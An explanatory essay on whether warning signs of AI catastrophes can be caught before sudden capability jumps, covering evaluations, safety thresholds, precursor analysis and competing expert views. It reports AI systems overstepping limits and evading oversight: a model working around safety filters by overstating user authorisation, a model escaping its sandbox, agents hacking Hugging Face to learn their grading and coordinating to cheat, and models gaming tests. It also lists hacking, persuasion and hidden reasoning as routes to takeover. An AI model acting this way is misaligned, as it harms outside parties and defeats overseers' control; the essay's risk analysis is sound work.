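# Can precursors of novel AI harms be detected before a sudden capability jump?

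## How dangerous AI capabilities are watched for

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers and some government bodies test models for such capabilities, mostly before release. Many developers have also published policies that state what they will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. This approach depends on the tests giving warning early enough to act on. They could fail to do so if a capability appeared suddenly between two rounds of tests, if the tests missed it, or if nobody had thought of the harm it made possible.

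### Why developers have to test for abilities

These models are general-purpose, so a single model can write software, answer medical questions and plan experiments. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. A second phase, post-training, shapes the result into an assistant. Engineers do not program the model's abilities one at a time or list them in advance. Developers know what data and how much computing power they used, but they have to find out afterwards whether the model can help someone design a virus.

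The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped produce, finds that capability gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. One such technique lets a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A model that fails a task in March may therefore manage it in June, with the same underlying parameters but better tools.

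A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens, for example, may still contain detailed information about them. Testers therefore try to bring out a model's best performance with prompting, tools and sometimes further training, a process called elicitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses the supporting software that suits it, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so testers may miss a dangerous capability.

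### One model from training to release

Anthropic, a leading developer, released a new model on 1 September 2026 in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model, describes most of the checks it went through.

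Anthropic began testing the model during training, using copies saved at several points, called snapshots. Some tests used a "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without safeguards, because the ordinary ones kept refusing biology tasks and so scored too low. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused. Some tests were automated. In others, specialists in virology and chemical defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic based its final judgement on the release candidate and on the trend across the earlier snapshots.

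Staff use a model before the public does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment and automated monitoring of internal use, training and evaluations. During the pilot use of Mythos 5.1, this monitoring caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases were fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

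Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but outside testers also took part. METR's results agreed with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Another partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. The developer sets the terms on which these testers work. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had no part in the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, which was a first for an Anthropic model. METR (2026) worked unpaid on the next model, Mythos 5.2, with remote access and some information from the company. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

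After release, Anthropic runs filters on live traffic, pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and gathers intelligence on misuse. It publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report on all its models together. The August report covered models as of 15 July. How often Anthropic runs a full round of tests therefore depends largely on how often it releases models, which is frequently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks after the previous release. METR had recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, almost seven weeks before the public saw the model, and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

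### Thresholds, frameworks and promises

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer must act. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference with participants from 11 countries, describes thresholds as points that "demand specific action". Developers usually set out their thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches one of them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The core of a framework is an if-then commitment, in which the company promises to take a particular measure if tests find a particular capability.

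One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, concerns known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says a model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophe. Developers use substitute tests because testing this directly would be a crime. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method, which is to choose tasks that represent the misuse, map the threshold to a measurable score on them, and prepare protections according to forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold.

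The results for Mythos 5.1 illustrate how much judgement is still needed after the tests are scored. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. A third test requires the model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and also evade DNA manufacturers' screening. The model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, short of even the "low concern" mark, but Anthropic doubts that much about real biology can be inferred from success on this test and intends to drop it. The company could not say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold. It treated the model as if it had and applied the CB-1 measures, which include live filters and security against theft of the model.

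To reach the next threshold, CB-2, a model would have to be able to replace the rare specialists a well-funded team needs to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not, because it had few new ideas and poor strategic judgement. A further threshold concerns AI research, and one sign of reaching it is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI itself. A finding that a model is below a threshold can quickly become outdated. Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in September, but in November Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentioned a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

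### Two measures of general progress

Tests for particular dangers give little information about how fast models are improving overall. To measure that, researchers often use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for any task length. If a person needs time t and the model's horizon is h, the curve has the form

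chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long GPT-5 could work alone, since models usually finish a task several times faster. GPT-5's success rate also varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on a capable newcomer to the project, who would need longer than a colleague who already knows it.

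Long horizons are much less certain than short ones, because the set contains few long tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on an account in The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

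In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A large jump on the chart may thus reflect only a modest gain in ability.

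The other criticism is that the tasks are too tidy, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for real work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting one measure to the other adds error, but the error would have to be very large to explain a gap of that size. METR says much the same about its tasks. Its November update added work that calls for judgement, and the models did worse on it. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, Newsroom America reports. The time horizon is best read as a measure of progress on well-defined technical work.

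The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. It exists because single benchmarks wear out: once most models score near the top, a test no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out how to join old tests to new ones. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B connect all three. The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and the expected score depends on the gap between them:

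expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is the steepness of that benchmark.

Only differences between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are meaningful, so Epoch AI fixed the scale in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra is therefore 16 points ahead of GPT-5, which is itself 20 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The overall score can hide differences between domains. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164. A high score also does not guarantee that a model can do ordinary work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two top-ranked models real tasks from Epoch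 AI's own office, and neither met the standard for an employee.

Both measures provide a trend line, which is needed to tell whether a new model is a surprise, but neither detects a particular danger.

### Acting before the evidence is in

When tests hint at a danger but do not establish it, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma has been worsening because testing before release has become less reliable. It is now more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

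Shah and colleagues use the same term and favor caution, at least for severe harms, because nobody can wait to see one happen before deciding how to prevent it. They prepare for capabilities they can foresee and leave more speculative risks to later research. They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually, though progress may still be very fast in calendar time. This would let developers test, learn and adjust with each generation of models. If the assumption is wrong, they expect that developers will very likely have missed some major problem.

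### What the law requires

Most of these practices are voluntary, but the European Union and California have made some of them law. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations to have. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission can impose fines for breaches from 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply.

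California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. In September 2026, Anthropic named both the Californian act and the EU code among the rules it has to meet. Neither the act nor the code sets a test score at which a company must hold a model back, so developers largely set their own thresholds.

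## What a precursor is, and the argument that some catastrophes would have none

A threshold can only work if something measurable changes before the harm occurs. Such a change is a precursor, which is an observable event or measurement that comes before a harm and leads an informed observer to consider that harm more likely. A model's rising score on virology questions can be a precursor of a biological attack, and a hairline crack can be a precursor of a burst pipe. The definition requires an informed observer because someone who does not know how pipes fail would not recognize the crack as a warning.

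A forecast differs from a precursor because someone can make a forecast before anything has happened. An engineer who predicts from the drawings that a hull will fail is forecasting, while a change in the hull's measured strain is a precursor. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Near misses are usually precursors, but a rising test score is a precursor even though nothing has yet come close to going wrong. A warning shot is a limited harm or near miss visible enough to change what decision-makers believe or do, so whether an accident was a warning shot depends on how people reacted.

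### Nuclear plants: precursors with a number attached

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has searched for precursors systematically since 1979. Its programme, described in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, ranks events at American nuclear plants by how close they came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. When something has gone wrong at a plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, staff calculate the probability that core damage would have followed, given the equipment that had already failed. When they discover a hidden fault, such as a pump that would not have started, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

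Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the other generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the operators would then have had a 1 in 100 chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage was 1 in 5,000. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if that probability is above about 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is above 1 in 1,000. The storm would therefore be a precursor, even though the second generator worked.

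Plant operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors. The NRC uses the results to follow trends over ten years and to check whether its other safety programmes are working.

AI developers lack the knowledge that makes this calculation possible. Engineers designed a reactor's safety systems one by one, so they can write down the sequences of failures that lead to core damage. They also know from decades of operation how often each part fails. Nobody can write down all the sequences by which a general-purpose model might contribute to a catastrophe, and developers replace the model within months.

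### The Titan: a precursor that people misread

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When people said the hull would fail, the company answered that its acoustic sensors and strain gauges would reveal any damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, retell the story in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told senior management that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise tests with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him.

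Lochridge was right that if the hull gives way milliseconds after the sensors react, the pilot has no time to surface. But the sensors also recorded a much earlier warning sign. On 15 July 2022, as the Titan came up from its 80th dive, passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges afterwards showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, said at the time that the submersible had shifted in its frame. The BBC reported that the sensor data later pointed to delamination, in which the layers of carbon fibre separate. The Titan made several more deep dives without trouble before it imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and the other four people aboard.

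The lead time from the bang to the implosion was 11 months, long enough to scan the hull or retire it. US Coast Guard investigators concluded that OceanGate should have analysed the data from that dive and acted on it, according to *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely Preventable*. The US National Transportation Safety Board, in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), likewise lists the company's "flawed analysis" of its sensor data among the safety issues. OceanGate therefore had both a forecast, from Lochridge, and a precursor, from its own gauges. The bang could also have been a warning shot, but it changed nobody's mind at the company. Thirteen successful dives to the Titanic in the two years before the accident probably made the hull look safer than it was, although each dive stressed it further.

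### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies have to watch for attacks without the kind of failure statistics that exist for reactors. Their method, called indications and warning, is to decide in advance which observable signs would suggest a developing threat, then look for them. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to loss of control. Loss of control is a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent or reverse the result.

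The Institute separates indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. It proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to be aligned
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people in charge
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
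- competently pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend
- gradual drift in behaviour after release.

It finds that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. Warning levels run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a breakdown of control with large-scale harm). At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 combines widespread incidents, several indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm.

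The incidents of summer 2026 do not fit this scale well. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes this case and several like it. The agents were still in testing, which suggests level 1. But they had also gained access without permission, pursued a goal nobody intended and attacked an outside company, which is closer to level 4. On the scale, danger spreads from the laboratory into ordinary use, but these agents harmed an outside company directly from the laboratory.

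The levels also have no probabilities attached, so a government cannot work out how much more likely a catastrophe has become when the level rises from 2 to 3. The NRC, by contrast, can say that one event was a hundred times more serious than another. The levels still help engineers and officials agree beforehand on what they would treat as alarming. That works best if control is lost gradually, as the Institute thinks most likely.

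### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose that 1 model release in 50 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous releases but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 releases, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

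In general, if p is the share of releases that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous releases the test catches and f the false alarm rate,

chance that an alarm is right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The false alarm rate matters most here. Cutting it from 10% to 1% would raise the chance that an alarm is correct to about 65%, while catching every dangerous release would raise it only to about 17%. Giving only the 116 flagged releases a second test of the same quality would raise that chance to 62% if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, but would also miss about two more dangerous releases. The NRC's method is similar, with a quick screening of all the reports and a slow analysis of a few.

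A developer who dismissed every alarm from the original test would be right 84% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that engineers will tend to decide a given warning "probably wasn't real", because researchers often cannot tell whether a model that behaves badly in an experiment is pursuing a goal or playing a role. The engineers may usually be correct, Yudkowsky and Soares write, but that is not good enough when a single failure is lethal. A 16% chance that an alarm is real justifies a response that reliably prevents the harm, as long as the harm would be more than about six and a half times as bad as the response. Delaying a release for a month easily meets that condition if the alternative is a pandemic. The difficulty is political, because a company that delays six releases for every real danger will seem to be raising false alarms.

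### Four links

A warning is useful only if four things are true:

1. Something measurable precedes the harm.
2. The tests in use reveal it.
3. Someone recognises what it means.
4. Enough time remains to respond. The lead time has to be longer than the response time, which covers interpreting the warning, deciding and acting.

Some catastrophes would arrive without a useful warning, the argument goes, because at least one of these four links would fail. If each link holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To get a useful warning nine times out of ten, each link would have to hold more than 97% of the time.

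The links are probably not independent, and this changes the answer a great deal. A useful warning comes 80% of the time if they all fail in the same cases, but only 20% of the time if each fails in different cases, because the failures then add up to 80%. There are reasons to expect some of both. People who understand a danger well tend to have good tests for it, can interpret the results and have a response ready, so the links succeed together. They would fail together for a danger nobody has thought of. But strengthening one link can also weaken another. More sensitive tests raise more false alarms, which makes people less likely to take the true ones seriously, and careful interpretation leaves less time to respond.

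Multiplying the probabilities that each link holds, given that the earlier ones did, gives the reliability of the whole chain without assuming independence. But nobody has the data to estimate those probabilities for AI, so the 41% only illustrates how a chain of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole.

The strong conclusion is that some catastrophes would have no precursor at all, and only this conclusion would make monitoring pointless. A weaker conclusion is much more common and easier to defend: a precursor exists, but tests miss it, people misread it, or it comes too late. Better tests help with a precursor that would otherwise be missed, and a better understanding of AI helps people interpret one they have seen. If the precursor comes too late, the options are to prepare the response beforehand or to slow development.

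The plausibility of the strong conclusion depends partly on who counts as an informed observer. If the observer is the best-informed person alive, a sign that nobody can yet interpret is not a precursor, and some AI catastrophes might well have none. If the observer has a complete theory of how AI systems work, almost every harm would have precursors. Much of the argument is therefore about what people know today. The Titan had a precursor by either definition, because engineers in 2022 knew enough about carbon fibre to want the hull inspected.

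### Yudkowsky and Soares: warnings without a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares expect today's models to contain "all sorts of subtle tells" that would look clearer in hindsight, so they do not argue that some catastrophes would have no precursors. They claim that nobody can interpret these signs. To do so, researchers would need to know what drives an AI's behaviour and how those drives would change as it became more capable or gained the ability to change itself. Without that knowledge, a company can take many measurements and still not know which ones indicate danger or how to respond.

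OceanGate is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example, but it fits their point imperfectly. They say the company lacked a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, which it needed to know which measurements were dangerous. Yet Lochridge and outside experts understood the danger well enough to ask for the right precautions, and the Coast Guard thought the company should have acted on the data at the time. The way the company was run contributed at least as much to the failure as the lack of a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares partly anticipate this objection. They grant that experts guessed the Titan's problems in advance and could explain the implosion from the wreckage, but they think AI is in a worse position because nobody could work out after a disaster what the system had been thinking. If they are right, better management alone would not be enough, though it would still help, since a company can stop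 when it sees something it does not understand.

*Will there be warning shots?*, another page on the book's website, argues that a clear warning shot is unlikely. An AI capable enough to take over would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any visible disaster would probably involve a much weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world quickly needs better AI to defend against pandemics. Weaker systems may also do nothing alarming enough to serve as a warning, since the page argues that the damage an AI does would not grow in proportion to its capability.

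Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to the warnings, which they call the "Lemoine effect". The first model that tries to escape in a contrived experiment does so rarely and may be playing a role, and by the time a later model tries harder, the story is no longer news. They also don't trust governments to react sensibly to a large shock. Some researchers suspected that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, yet in August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely without restriction. They conclude that governments should halt the development of the most advanced AI now. They still want people to prepare for warning shots, because those who already have a plan tend to have an advantage in a crisis.

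The speed of AI progress is another reason to doubt that there will be enough time. Yudkowsky, Soares and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a halt, make this case in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They write that within about a year, AI went from never having won a match of the board game Go against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. An observer waiting for AI to reach human level would have had little time to act on the warning. However, Go may be a poor guide to tasks that involve people or physical experiments, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can improve by playing against itself.

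### Irving: agreement will come too late

Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim precision. The estimate reflects several basic disputes about AI that he thinks will remain open until it is too late to change course. He believes that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, so he wants to pause AI development now.

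*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises Irving's view that such an AI would need only four kinds of skill: hacking, to take over computers and move between them; persuading people to act for it; hiding its thoughts; and coordinating with other agents. Irving says these skills are very close to ones that companies train for on purpose.

In Irving's view, the danger would be visible, because researchers can measure hacking and persuasion, and both would rise for years before a catastrophe. An AI that hides its thoughts would make the tests less reliable, but Irving thinks the greater obstacle is that experts will keep disagreeing about what the same results mean. If he is right, requiring agreement before acting amounts to deciding not to act. His essay is less helpful on how a government should choose when to pause and what evidence it should require before starting again.

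### Christiano: slightly weaker systems come first

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, has long been the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, the view that AI will transform the world in steps instead of one leap. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, because many people are trying and the slightly worse version is already valuable. He made this precise by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss.

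The usual objection is human evolution. Chimpanzees have no space programme, and on an evolutionary timescale humans acquired one almost at once. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that primates a tenth of the way to being hominids do not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas AI developers do select for useful abilities and so will pick up the early, partial gains that evolution passed over. This reply is strong for abilities people pay for, but weaker for those nobody is trying to produce, such as deceiving overseers, which might grow unmeasured as a side effect of other training.

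If Christiano is right, there will be many chances to notice a danger instead of one. If three successive models each give an independent 41% chance of a useful warning, the figure worked out above, the chance of at least one useful warning is 79%. But the chances may not be independent. OceanGate had several dives after the bang in which to reconsider, but it kept the same mistaken belief about the hull throughout.

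A gradual takeoff can still happen quickly, and Christiano is now worried about the near future. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He is concerned about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. He thinks that within six months of that research being fully automated, AI could make more progress in algorithms than people have made in almost a decade. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows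 down.

That forecast is hard to reconcile with his 2018 prediction. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years, and if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon made the economy double within a year, there would be no time for the four-year doubling to come first. Slightly weaker systems could still precede superintelligence, but each might exist for only a few weeks and only inside the company that built it. Christiano also told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond. He therefore now shares Irving's worry about time, but gives it much lower odds.

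### OpenAI: learning from each release

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, or releasing AI in many steps, rests on the same expectation of continuity. *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition gives people, governments and institutions time to understand AI and adapt. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) adds that if progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the present one. Millions of users try things that no tester would think of. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days after they complained. Keeping AI in the laboratory until it was very powerful would remove such warnings and leave society unprepared for the final system.

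Yudkowsky and Soares reply that trial and error works only for people who can find out why something failed. NASA's engineers understood every component and could trace the probable causes of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. They point out that flattery was still a problem in August 2025. Their criticism is fair about how deeply companies understand their models, but less fair about iterative deployment, which revealed the flaw while the developer could still withdraw the update.

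A more serious problem for OpenAI's case is that models can now be dangerous before they are released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. Users cannot give early warning about systems they have never used, so the more a company relies on unreleased models, the less it learns from users.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did, but they reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In their September 2026 follow-up, they maintain that the year's incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because rogue agents became public knowledge while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. The public also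 reacted fiercely even though the harm was fairly small, which counts against the prediction that people would be indifferent.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They want society to identify specific risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and build defences against each. They favour controlling the agents themselves through security measures that limit what an AI can do, regardless of its aims. They write that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will need better ones. This is a direct answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, because a company can cut off an AI's internet access without a theory of the AI's motives.

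They also admit several mistakes. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how fast it could improve in a single field such as hacking. This last mistake matters most here because progress that is smooth on average can still be abrupt in the one ability that makes a particular harm possible.

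*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some policy conclusions of the "normal technology" view may be right but objects to the reasoning, arguing that a technology can have gradual effects without resembling earlier technologies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), writing on the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe the same summer as a series of AI "civilizations" that secretly coordinated to cheat, gain resources and get onto the internet. They say the agents began breaking loose in May and OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July.

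Both sides expected clumsy agents to get caught, so catching some is weak evidence for either side. Agents that hid well would not appear in the record. The reaction to the incidents is more informative, because Yudkowsky and Soares had expected very little reaction. But under the definition used here, public anger makes the attack a warning shot only if the anger changed what decision-makers believe or do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves treat lasting change in companies' behavior as a separate question.

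## What counts as a sudden jump in capability

Much of the dispute over early warning turns on whether AI abilities arrive gradually or in jumps. A capability jump is a gain between two successive checks that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted. Very different events fit that description:

- In a score artefact, the model improves smoothly, but the method of scoring makes the improvement look like a leap.
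- In a break in trend, progress really does leave its earlier path, for instance because developers have found a better way to train models.
- At a usefulness threshold, an ability that has grown steadily becomes just good enough for some purpose, and its effects appear all at once.
- With sparse checks, an ability grows steadily between two tests or releases that are far apart, and observers see only the two ends.

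One event can be several of these at once, but the difference still matters. Testers can remove a score artefact by scoring differently, and they can fix sparse checks by checking more often, but neither would remove a real break in trend.

### Abilities that small models lacked

The idea that language models can suddenly gain abilities became prominent in 2022. Researchers already knew that a model's overall error in predicting text falls smoothly as its size and training compute increase. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which performance did not improve smoothly. The paper defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not.

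One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until they had 68 billion. In another test, models judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

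These skills are harmless, but the pattern worried people who work on AI safety. If nobody could predict from the small models that a larger one would learn to add, it might also learn other skills that nobody had predicted.

Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might partly explain sudden jumps, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can hide gradual improvement. They thought this explanation was incomplete, since they also found sudden gains on tasks where the model only has to choose between options. But on six tasks, the probability that models assigned to the correct answers was already rising in small models whose scores were still near chance. For those tasks, at least, this probability was an early sign of progress that the usual scores concealed.

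### The mirage argument

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a theory. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has L tokens, then

chance of a perfect answer ≈ p^L,

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p).

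As models grow, p, the chance of getting each token right, rises gradually. The expected number of wrong tokens falls in proportion, while the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The formula treats mistakes as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit they are not, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

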